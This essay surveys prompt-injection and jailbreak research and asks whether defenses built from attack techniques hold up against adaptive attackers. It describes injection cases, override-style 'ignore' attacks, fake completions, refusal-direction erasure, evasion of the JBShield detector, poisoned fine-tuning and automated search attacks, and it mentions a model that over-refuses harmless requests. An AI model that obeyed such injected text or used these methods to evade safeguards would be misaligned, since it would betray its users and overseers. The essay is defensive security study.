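# Do defenses built from attack techniques survive attackers who adapt to them?

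## Attack techniques, defenses and attackers who adapt

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to refuse harmful requests. Some companies also build agents, systems in which a model reads email, browses the web or runs code for someone, and they need the model to obey only that person. Attackers have found ways around both the refusals and this restriction, and researchers have learned something from each successful attack about how to steer a model.

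If a string of odd-looking characters can make a model more likely to comply, some other string may make it more likely to refuse. An *attack-derived defense* is a safeguard that reuses the mechanism of a known attack to protect the model. In *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) reasoned that the attacker wants the model to ignore one instruction and follow another, and that the defender wants the same thing with the two instructions swapped. It is less clear what happens once the attacker learns of the defense and adapts. The answer depends on a few terms that researchers do not always use in the same sense.

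### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot trained not to write insulting verses about real people might refuse to write a rude limerick about the mayor, but write it when the user asks for a comedy scene in which a poet recites it.

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in data that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of doing the user's task. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruiting software that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

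A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but refusing in response to an injection is only a partial success. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that the user's own task still has to be done. The recruiter wants the CV scored, so the model has to ignore the planted sentence and keep using the text around it. A technique that makes refusal more likely therefore suits jailbreaks better than injections.

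### Why models confuse instructions with data

Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Before a model answers, the software around it joins everything into one token sequence: the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message, any retrieved documents, and a marker after which the reply begins. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) divides a prompt into instruction, data and response, with delimiters between them. But the delimiters are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to treat the words after one delimiter as commands and the words after another as data.

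NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces many security flaws in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. It compares them to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for data. David C thinks the comparison is misleading. Engineers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which guarantee that the database never runs a user's entry as a command. A language model has no comparable place to enforce a guarantee, because it only computes the next token.

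Developers train models to respect role markers, the delimiters that label text as system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and so on. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how much this training affects a model's internal state. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal state, which marker surrounded a token. Since the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b and found that its scores depended on the style of the text and hardly on the markers. Passages of the model's reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the entire conversation was labeled as user text.

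The researchers also used this finding to build an attack that plants imitation reasoning in a user's message or a web page. It succeeded about 60% of the time across six models that resisted ordinary attacks almost perfectly. When they rephrased the planted text to keep its argument but remove the model's characteristic style, the success rate fell to 10%.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further by offering a proof that a model representing instructions and data in one shared space cannot prevent injection perfectly unless its architecture enforces a separation. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that attacks with faked reasoning, which seem closely related to the one just described, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained against an automated attacker.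 The shared stream makes it hard to guarantee that no injection will succeed, but it does not determine how often attacks succeed.

A *channel* is any place where someone can write into the model's computation: the system prompt, the user's text, retrieved data, the start of the reply, the model's internal activations, or its weights (the numbers learned in training). Attackers differ in which channels they can reach, and one view is that this access usually determines whether the attacker or the defense wins.

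### Four techniques and their reversals

*Suffix optimization* automates the search for a jailbreak. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the user's request intact and appended a string of tokens, the *adversarial suffix*, which a program then improved step by step. Such a program needs a number to improve. Aiming at one complete harmful answer would be too rigid, since many answers would do, so they aimed only at the opening of the reply: a phrase that agrees and repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about the mayor." (A bare "Sure" would not do, because a suffix could earn it by changing the subject.) If q is the request, s the suffix and y* the wanted opening, the program looks for the s that minimizes

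L(s) = −log p(y* | q, s)

This loss is zero when the model is certain to begin with y*, about 0.7 when the probability is one half, and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. In each round, the program shortlists replacement tokens using gradients, which estimate how each replacement would change the loss. It then tries a batch of them and keeps the best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual budget for a 20-token suffix as 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries. A defender reverses the technique by optimizing a string that makes a refusal or another safe reply likely, and placing it in the prompt ahead of time.

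*Prefilling* skips the search and writes the opening of the reply directly. Whoever runs the model fixes the first k tokens of its reply, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ. The model then draws the next token from P(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ), where x is the request, just as it would if it had generated those tokens itself. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) argue in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that this works because safety training often raises the probability of refusal words immediately after a harmful request, and those words become unlikely once the reply has opened agreeably. They tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and all 50 were vulnerable. A defender can use the same technique by fixing an opening that leads toward a safe reply.

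*Steering* acts inside the model. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, its *activations*. Write h for that list. Someone with access to it can add a fixed *steering vector* v, scaled by a strength λ:

h′ = h + λv

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to compute v, which is to take the average activations over examples that show the wanted behavior and subtract the average over examples that do not. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models, subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones to get a *refusal direction*. Erasing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model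 declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes several refusal directions from different sets of prompts, so referring to a single refusal direction is a useful simplification. A defender reverses the steering attack by adding the refusal direction where the attacker would subtract it. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) proposes using erasure defensively as well, cleaning a steering vector from an untrusted source by projecting the refusal direction out of it.

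*Attack generation* uses a second model to invent attacks. The attacking model writes a candidate, the target responds, and the attacking model is rewarded if the attack worked. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful patterns more frequent. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way against a population of defending models that were learning at the same time, using as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. In a replica of an earlier injection contest, GPT-Red found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In *adversarial training*, a defender trains the target on such attacks so that it behaves correctly under them. In the stricter, min-max form, the attacks keep improving while the target learns.

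### Success rates, access and adaptation

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, as the study defines it. Chen and colleagues counted an injection as successful if the reply contained the answer to the planted task. On the open model Llama 3 8B, simply adding an instruction to the data worked in 96 of 208 cases (46%). With one of their defenses built from attack techniques, it worked in 23 (11%).

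Attack success rates from different studies may not measure the same thing. If attack A works on requests 1 to 6 out of ten harmful requests, and attack B works on requests 5 to 9, the best single attack has a success rate of 60%, but an attacker who can try both has a success rate of 90%. Struppek and colleagues report both kinds of figure for prefilling. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests against GLM-4.7, while using every available strategy brought success close to 100% for nearly all the large models they compared. They also ran a baseline without any attack, asking each question 115 times, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. A low success rate from one try per request can therefore understate how vulnerable a model is.

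An attacker's access matters as much as budget. With *white-box* access, the attacker has the model's weights, internal states and gradients. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who also see the probabilities of possible tokens from those who see only the finished text. Suffix optimization in its original form needs gradients, so it requires white-box access to some model, though not necessarily the target. In 2023 Zou and colleagues transferred suffixes from small open models to commercial ones, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. An attacker may also know a defense without being able to alter it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, for example, assumes an attacker who knows the prompt format and all of the defender's special tokens but can write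 only in the data.

A *static attack* is one prepared without regard to the defense under test, typically a string from a published collection. An *adaptive attack* is one designed or optimized against that particular defense. He et al. warn that "adaptive" has two meanings. Machine-learning researchers tend to mean an attacker who knows the defense, while security researchers mean one who keeps querying the target and refining the attack. The definition here covers both, and a demanding test uses an attacker who does both.

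Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt-based defenses: Spotlighting, which marks off part of the prompt with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. The static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that revised its attacks based on earlier results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses.

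### What would count as inherited fragility

An attack-derived defense may fail such a test because it shares the property that made the original attack easy to undo or replace (*inherited fragility*). It may also fail because adaptive attackers currently beat nearly every defense, whatever its origin. Only inherited fragility would be a reason to avoid building defenses from attacks.

For the claim to be testable, it has to predict something that general weakness does not. One prediction concerns the route of the attack: it should work by disabling the defense's own component. Steering gives a clean example. Let r be a refusal direction of length one, and let the defender add λr to the activations. An attacker who can write to the same activations afterwards, and who erases the component along r, is left with

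(h + λr) − ((h + λr)·r) r = h − (h·r) r

The λ has dropped out, so whatever value the defender chose, the result is the same as if the defender had added nothing. The other prediction is that a defense not built from an attack technique should hold up better on the same model against an attacker with the same access and budget. Without that comparison, we can tell from a 95% attack success rate that a defense is weak, but not why.

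By these standards, much of the best-known evidence doesn't prove inheritance. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defenses, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The 12 include stand-alone filters and schemes that rely on a secret. When so many defenses fail, one more failure is weak evidence that a defense's origin made it vulnerable. For prompt-based defenses, one of which was produced by gradient-based optimization, they also report no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeed with the defense and those that succeed without it. This suggests that attackers got past these defenses without exploiting anything specific to them.

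*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes an attack that targets how a detector works. JBShield measures directions in a model's activations rather than adding them. It flags a prompt only if two scores, one for "toxic" content and one for signs of a jailbreak, both exceed their thresholds. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for suffix attacks on Llama-3-8B, including attacks whose objective they had altered to disturb the two scores. Derya and Sunar instead altered the objective to suppress the refusal direction and keep the toxic score low. Lowering that one score was enough to evade detection, and their attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. Recalibrating the detector did not help, and they call the flaw structural.

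JBShield's failure does involve its own component, but that doesn't mean directions of this kind are unsuitable for defenses. Derya and Sunar went on to build another detector from the refusal direction, reading it at several layers and token positions at once. Their strongest attack with full knowledge of that detector reached a 7% success rate and took thirteen times as much computation. This suggests that JBShield's weak point was its rule for combining two readings, each from a single layer. However, Derya and Sunar reported the 7% for their own detector, just as JBShield's developers once reported zero for theirs.

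## The case for building defenses out of attacks

The argument for attack-derived defenses starts from Chen and colleagues' observation that attackers and defenders both want the model to drop one instruction and follow another. If a certain kind of text makes models abandon whatever they were last told to do, it should help whichever side uses it.

The developer also has advantages that the attacker lacks. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask, while the developer's software has the user's exact words. The software assembles the prompt, so the developer decides what comes last and can use the model's real role markers. A technique that works for an attacker without these advantages ought to work at least as well for a defender who has them. Such a defense is also easy to add, because it only requires some extra text in the prompt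 and no training.

Chen and colleagues first posted their version of this argument in November 2024 and presented it in July 2025 at ACL, a large computational linguistics conference. They called the added text a *shield prompt*.

### How a shield prompt works

Write I for the user's instruction, B for the harmless part of the data, J for the injected instruction, and a for any text the attacker puts in front of J to make the model obey it. If ⊕ means joining two pieces of text, an undefended model reads

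I ⊕ B ⊕ a ⊕ J

The defender adds a shield prompt p and then repeats the user's instruction:

I ⊕ B ⊕ a ⊕ J ⊕ p ⊕ I

The ending p ⊕ I has the same form as the attacker's a ⊕ J. Each is text that dismisses what came before, followed by an instruction. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a hotel's reviews, and one review might contain a hidden instruction to advertise a casino. The model receives the request, all the reviews, the shield, and then the request again. The developer doesn't need to find the bad review or know that one exists, because the developer adds the shield after the data every time.

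Chen and colleagues made four shields out of three known attacks. In the *ignore* attack, which Perez and Ribeiro described in 2022, the attacker tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The *escape* attack uses special characters that imitate deleting the preceding text. In a *fake completion*, which Simon Willison described in 2023, the attacker writes a made-up reply so that the earlier task seems finished and the next instruction looks like a new one. The first three shields each use one of these attacks. The fourth is a fake completion written with the real role markers from the model's own chat template, so the input looks like a finished exchange followed by a new request from the user.

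The tests of the shields used three open models in two settings. The 208 direct cases represent an application with a fixed task, such as summarizing, where the attacker supplies the text it processes. In the 2,000 indirect cases, the injected instruction is in material that the application retrieves.

On Llama 3 in the direct setting, a shield cut the success rate of the *combined* attack, which joins several of these techniques, from 76.92% to 1.44%, or from 160 cases to 3. The success rate of suffixes optimized with gradients fell from 87.01% to 9.61%. The scoring favored the attacker, since a reply could count as a successful attack even if it also did what the user wanted.

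### How much of the effect comes from repeating the instruction

A shield adds text borrowed from an attack and puts the user's instruction at the end of the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching makes only the second change, so its results show roughly what the formula would achieve with p left empty.

Chen and colleagues used it as a baseline, and *Robustness via Referencing* (2025), a later defense paper from the same group, reports its results on a direct test, also with 208 cases. Repeating the instruction reduced the combined attack's success rate from 79.33% to 39.90% on Llama 3 8B, from 84.13% to 37.50% on Qwen2 7B, and from 82.21% to 50.00% on Llama 3.1 8B. So position alone prevented around half of the successful attacks. The comparison between the two studies is approximate because their undefended rates differ by a few points, but that difference is too small to explain the gap on Llama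 3 between about 40% with repetition and 1.44% with the borrowed text. This is probably the best evidence that the borrowed text itself helps.

Attack techniques are appealing as a basis for defenses because attackers have already found out what models respond to. Text that a defender merely expects to help can make attacks more successful. *Robustness via Referencing* also tested a reminder that stresses the importance of following the original instruction. On Qwen2 7B, the reminder raised the success rate of a plain injection from 50.48% to 58.17%, and that of the combined attack from 84.13% to 87.02%.

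Repeating the instruction did little harm to accuracy in the same experiments. Accuracy on a sentiment task fell by 0.53 percentage points on average, and accuracy on question answering rose in five of six comparisons. These figures are for repetition alone, and the text a shield adds could have its own side effects.

For gradient-based suffixes, the borrowed text may matter much less. *TopicAttack* (2025), which has the same lead author as the shield-prompt study, tested such suffixes on a different set of 900 cases. Repeating the user's instruction cut their success from 96.11% to 20.00% on Llama 3 8B and from 97.22% to 26.44% on Qwen2 7B. This may be because the optimizer had fitted the suffix to one exact prompt, and any text placed after the suffix changes what the model computes next. If so, almost any text in the shield's place would have produced most of the fall from 87.01% to 9.61%.

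### Do stronger attacks make stronger defenses?

Chen and colleagues report that, with one exception, more effective attack techniques tend to produce more effective defenses. If this held generally, defenders could use each new attack to build a defense against it, and they would benefit from the work attackers put into improving their methods.

Researchers who train models to resist injections make a similar claim. *LocalAlign* (2026) argues that a good defense should expose the model to stronger adversarial examples during training, and it criticizes two earlier methods, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, for training on templated or hand-designed injections. ReFAT, which trains a model while simulating the loss of its refusal direction, follows similar reasoning. But training on a strong attack teaches the model to withstand that attack, whereas a strong shield prompt works only if the model remains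 susceptible to the technique. A model that had learned to disregard fake completions would presumably disregard the defender's as well. Evidence that stronger attacks improve training is therefore weak evidence that they improve shield prompts.

The evidence for shield prompts rests on four shields. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, and 4 of those rankings match a given order either exactly or with one pair of neighbors swapped, so a match that close would occur by chance one time in six. Testing on several models adds less evidence than the number of models suggests, because the models were trained in similar ways and were tested on the same four shields.

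The fourth shield differs from the others in strength and also in its use of template tokens that the attacker supposedly cannot write. Its results could therefore reflect the defender's privileges rather than the quality of the attack behind it. Without it, only three techniques remain, and their order would match that closely by chance half the time.

Even the ranking of the attacks depends on the setting. In the tests of Llama 3 8B without defenses in *Robustness via Referencing*, the ignore attack was much stronger than the escape attack in the direct setting (65.38% against 44.71%) but slightly weaker in the indirect setting (73.22% against 75.11%). Anyone using attack strength to predict which defense will work better therefore needs to specify the setting in which strength is measured.

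The study also left out the attacks that would have tested the rule best. None of the four shields reverses the combined attack, although in the group's later direct tests this was the strongest hand-written attack on two of three models. Chen and colleagues also didn't reverse gradient-based attacks, explaining in their limitations that earlier studies had found gradient-based defenses unsatisfactory. That was reasonable for researchers seeking a practical defense. But optimized suffixes were among the most effective attacks they tested, so if the earlier studies were right that they make poor defenses, this would count against the rule. Other researchers have tried optimizing defensive text, in methods such as RPO and PAT.

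TopicAttack, a newer attack, uses an invented conversation to lead the model gradually from the document's subject to the injected instruction, so that the instruction no longer seems abrupt. It was the strongest attack in nearly all of the chatbot tests in *TopicAttack*. If stronger attacks make stronger defenses, a gradual transition back to the user's question should protect even better than a fake completion. *TopicAttack* uses the technique only for attack, so this prediction is still open.

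### What writing last is worth

In the shield-prompt experiments, the defender's instruction to ignore the attacker's text always came after that text. Many real applications work this way, since the developer controls the end of the prompt. But the defender's position means that the experiments didn't test attack and defense on equal terms, even though both used the same technique.

*TopicAttack* offers some evidence about why the last position helps. It measured how much attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier token when computing the next) went to the injected instruction and to the original one. Attacks with a higher ratio of injected to original attention succeeded more often. Repeating the original instruction just before the reply may pull attention back to the user's task. This finding is a correlation, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

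An attacker can prepare for the developer repeating the original instruction at the end of the prompt, even if the attacker can't write anything after it. TopicAttack includes a component intended to keep the model on the injected instruction when this happens. The table compares the success rates of TopicAttack and the combined attack on 900 question-answering cases with an instruction hidden in a document.

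| Model | Combined attack, no defense | Combined attack, instruction repeated | TopicAttack, no defense | TopicAttack, instruction repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 86.67% | 49.89% | 87.89% | 79.78% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.78% | 33.22% | 96.78% | 60.44% |
| Qwen2 72B | 91.67% | 13.11% | 97.22% | 47.44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.11% | 19.00% | 99.78% | 99.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.33% | 16.22% | 100.00% | 61.89% |

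A developer who tested repetition on GPT-4.1 with only the older, combined attack would have overestimated the defense. That attack succeeded about 16% of the time, while different text in the same place succeeded almost 62% of the time. In a second set of questions, removing the component aimed at repeated instructions reduced TopicAttack's success against Prompt Sandwiching on Llama 3.1 8B from 72.67% to 46.78%. So a good part of the attack's advantage came from anticipating the defense.

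Still, repeating the instruction at the end prevented a noticeable share of the attacks on four of the five models in the table, including about half on Qwen2 72B. Spotlighting, which marks off the data instead, prevented hardly any on Qwen2 72B, where TopicAttack succeeded 96.44% of the time. Neither defense prevented many attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

Attackers who can keep revising their attacks seem to remove most of the remaining protection. The clearest case is the automated search by Nasr and colleagues, which nearly always beat Prompt Sandwiching. Human participants in the same study also produced 178 successful attacks against Prompt Sandwiching, compared with 265 against Spotlighting. Because these are counts rather than rates, they show that people could find such attacks but not how difficult it was. Attacks are even easier for someone who can corrupt the training data. Chen, Li and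 colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of a model's fine-tuning examples and then defeated repetition in every case of a phishing test (*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*).

### Two assumptions behind the shields

The template shield relies on the application filtering the model's special tokens out of all incoming data. This is easy because the tokens are known strings that ordinary code can remove before the model reads anything. If the filter works, only the developer can write a real end-of-turn marker.

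Filtering stops attackers from writing the real tokens that mark who is speaking, but they may not need them, because a model may accept an imitation. Ye and colleagues found with planted reasoning that a model can infer who is speaking from the style of the text and give little weight to the tokens. Similarly, TopicAttack invents a conversation with made-up labels for the user and the assistant, since it assumes the attacker doesn't know the real ones, and it still succeeded in every undefended case on GPT-4.1.

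The other assumption is that there are two different instructions and the model should follow the first. But sometimes the attacker wants the model to do the user's task and give a false result, as Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIArena*, a platform for comparing injection attacks and defenses. Suppose a user asks when the library closes, and someone has planted the wrong time on the page. Sending the model back to the user's question doesn't help, because the planted text answers that question. Geng and colleagues found that many existing defenses fail in such cases. They didn't test shield prompts, but these seem unlikely to do better, since they only restore the user's task, which the attacker hasn't disturbed.

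### The missing test

Chen and colleagues do not report any attack optimized with a shield in place. The hand-written attacks were fixed phrases from earlier work. The gradient-based suffixes come closer to an adaptive attack, because a program fits them to a model, but fitting a suffix to a model is different from fitting it to that model with a shield. In the notation used above, with s for the suffix and y* for the opening the attacker wants, the ordinary attack minimizes

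L(s) = −log p(y* | I ⊕ B ⊕ J ⊕ s)

and an attack on the defended system minimizes

L(s) = −log p(y* | I ⊕ B ⊕ J ⊕ s ⊕ p ⊕ I)

The second is no harder to write down. The text after s stays fixed during the search, and gradients pass through it as usual. If the attacker doesn't know the instruction I, they can average the loss over several likely ones.

*Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), which appeared eight months before the shield-prompt study and which Chen and colleagues cite, had already tested adaptive attacks on defenses including Prompt Sandwiching. Injections optimized without regard to the defenses performed 32% worse than on an undefended model. When the researchers optimized the injections with the defenses in place, using only five training examples, the attack became more effective than it had been with no defense. A shield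 is longer and better chosen than a bare repetition, so the same method might do worse against it. But the result shows that a large drop in the success of suffixes optimized without a defense is little evidence of how well that defense will work against suffixes optimized to beat it.

In *Robustness via Referencing*, the group justifies not running such tests by calling adaptive attacks "highly impractical" because they require detailed knowledge of the system, which most developers don't publish. That is a fair objection to an attack that needs gradients and the exact shield, but it is much weaker against an attacker who can work by trial and error. Geng and colleagues' attack needs only the defended system's responses. A second model rewrites the injection using ten strategies. If all of them fail, it revises the text according to what went wrong, making it less conspicuous if the defense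 detected it and more forceful if the defended model ignored it.

Later measurements suggest how much static tests might understate attack success. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defenses, including Prompt Sandwiching, against fixed templates and then against attacks that revise themselves after each attempt. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the best attack against each defense averaged 21.7% for fixed templates and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps may be somewhat exaggerated because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases selected for being vulnerable. They are also averages, and Nasr and colleagues found far larger gaps for individual defenses.

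The 1.44% therefore measures how well a shield resists an attacker who doesn't expect one. It supports the claim that text discovered by attackers can redirect models on a defender's behalf, but it doesn't establish how secure the shield is. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) argues that every defense should be tested against both existing and adaptive attacks, across varied tasks, and that earlier studies fell short of this.

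For shield prompts, the most informative experiment would run the same adaptive attack, with the same budget, against each of the four shields and Prompt Sandwiching. If the shields still outperformed Prompt Sandwiching, the borrowed techniques would be useful even against a prepared attacker. If all five defenses performed about equally well, the techniques would have added nothing beyond the benefit of coming last in the prompt. If the shields did worse, that would be evidence that they inherit fragility from the attacks they are built on.

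## The case that these defenses fail once attackers respond

There is a general argument that attackers would win such a test. Once a developer releases a defense, changing it takes time. Meanwhile, attackers can study it, try out ideas in private, and use whatever works best. The developer could only test the defense against attacks that existed at the time, so the results are a poor guide to how it will perform against an attack written later with the defense in mind.

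This argument applies to filters as much as to shield prompts. It may apply more strongly to attack-derived defenses, because a developer who starts from a known attack could end up with a defense that works against that attack and little else.

### What moving second is worth

Suppose a company can choose between two defenses, D1 and D2, and an attacker can choose between two attacks, A1 and A2. The attack success rates are:

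| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5% | 60% |
| D2 | 60% | 5% |

A company that tests D1 only against A1 can truthfully report an attack success rate of 5%. Once D1 is in use, an attacker who has studied it will choose A2 and succeed 60% of the time. Replacing D1 with D2 doesn't help, because the attacker then switches to A1. If the attacker had to choose first, the company could pick the matching defense and hold the rate to 5%, so the 55-point difference comes entirely from the order of moves.

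The company can do better by hiding which defense is running. If its software flips a fair coin for each request, either attack will meet each defense half of the time, and its success rate will be

½ × 5% + ½ × 60% = 32.5%

The attacker can know about the coin as long as they can't see how it lands. A biased coin would be worse for the company. If the software chose D1 70% of the time, A2 would succeed 43.5% of the time.

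Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved similar results for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. They give an example of two classifiers that are each wrong on a quarter of ordinary inputs. An attacker who can shift the inputs by a limited distance makes either one wrong every time, but a defender who picks between them at random lowers the error rate to three quarters. They also proved that it doesn't matter who moves first when both sides can randomize. In the invented example, an attacker who flips a fair coin between A1 and A2 will succeed 32.5% of the time whatever the company does.

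Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues showed in *Randomization matters* (2020) that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case, provided the attacker incurs a small penalty for each change. On a standard set of small photographs, their mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained classifier. Both papers limit how far the attacker can change an input, whereas someone writing a prompt injection can use almost any text.

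Randomizing also gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. To an attacker, a defense that works 70% of the time means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works," according to *The Adversarial Mind*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. If the software flips the company's coin afresh for each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.675⁴, or about 79%.

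Choosing between D1 and D2 at random helps only if they have different weaknesses. If someone finds an attack A3 that succeeds 60% of the time against each, it will still succeed 60% of the time against a random choice between them. Two shield prompts might well share such a weakness, since they work in much the same way.

### How Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested the argument in practice. They posted their study in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026.

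Three of the 12 defenses work through the prompt: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, which adds an optimized defensive string. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model to resist injections, and Circuit Breakers trains it to resist jailbreaks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate programs that label text as safe or unsafe. Data Sentinel and MELON look for injections with a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

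RPO is clearly an attack-derived defense, since it reverses suffix optimization. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign also qualify, because their developers trained models on injections. Circuit Breakers and Data Sentinel are harder to classify. Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own internal states when they head toward harmful output, which resembles steering. Data Sentinel's developers trained its detector against simulated attackers. The remaining seven don't reuse an attack's mechanism, although developers trained at least three of the filters on examples of known attacks.

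All of the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to propose new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- The researchers used gradient-based suffix optimization only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks. The model had 32 sessions for each case, with five rounds of feedback per session.
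- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts while another model scores them from 1 to 10. It could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
- Human attackers wrote their own injections in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Each defense faced one or two of these methods.

The researchers assumed an attacker who knows the defense and will devote considerable resources to beating it. Their reinforcement-learning attacker was given the methods section of each defense's paper, and its attempts were scored using the probability the model assigned to the wanted text. Someone who sees only finished replies wouldn't have that probability. Against the filters, the search attack had access to the detector's confidence score. These assumptions favor the attacker, but they may not matter much. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information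 about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with it, so feedback from failed attempts was enough for most of the successes.

The attacker's goal also varied between tests. Eight of the defenses were tested on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, in which the attacker tries to make an agent take an action such as sending an email. RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For StruQ, the attacker had to make the model print a chosen phrase, and for Data Sentinel, the attacker had to switch the model from one text-classification task to another.

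### What happened to the defenses

Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% on AgentDojo for Meta-SecAlign. The table below compares the adaptive search attack with a fixed attack, a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. Meta-SecAlign has no results for Gemini because it is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defense | Built from an attack? | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed | Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive |
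|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 30% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Yes | n/a | n/a | 5% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | No | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | No | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% |
| Protect AI | No | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% |
| PromptGuard | No | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% |
| PIGuard | No | 0% | 71% | 1% | 61% |
| Model Armor | No | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% |
| MELON | No | 0% | 89% | 23% | 95% |

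The four defenses tested on other benchmarks did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case against StruQ and on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers. They also bypassed Data Sentinel every time, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defense. RPO, which puts its defensive string in the same prompt as the attacker's text, also failed.

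The results for GPT-5 Mini show that testing a defense against a fixed attack can reveal little about how well it works. The AgentDojo template never succeeded on this model, even with no added defense, so a defense that did nothing would have received a perfect score. But the search attack succeeded 75% of the time.

Spotlighting did appear to help GPT-5 Mini, reducing the search attack's success rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger attack budget to overcome this, and note that results vary a lot between runs. But they didn't test a larger budget, so a simple prompting defense may add some protection when the model is already fairly resistant.

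Newer models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, giving the attacker up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks with GPT-5.5, 0.59% with Kimi K2 and 2.05% with Sonnet 5. With revised injections, the rates were 65.23%, 95.41% and 30.66%. Sonnet 5 did worst of these three on the fixed test but was the hardest of all seven to attack adaptively. Some of the increase may come from having 64 attempts instead of one.

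In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was both the most resistant model and the strongest attacker. The share of attacks it resisted fell from 87% when the attacker had 150 queries to 66% at the largest budget.

### Ordinary defenses failed too

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and most of the filters were not derived from how an attack works, and adaptive attackers beat them about as often as they beat the defenses built from attacks. The failures alone therefore don't show that defenses inherit a weakness from the attacks they were built from.

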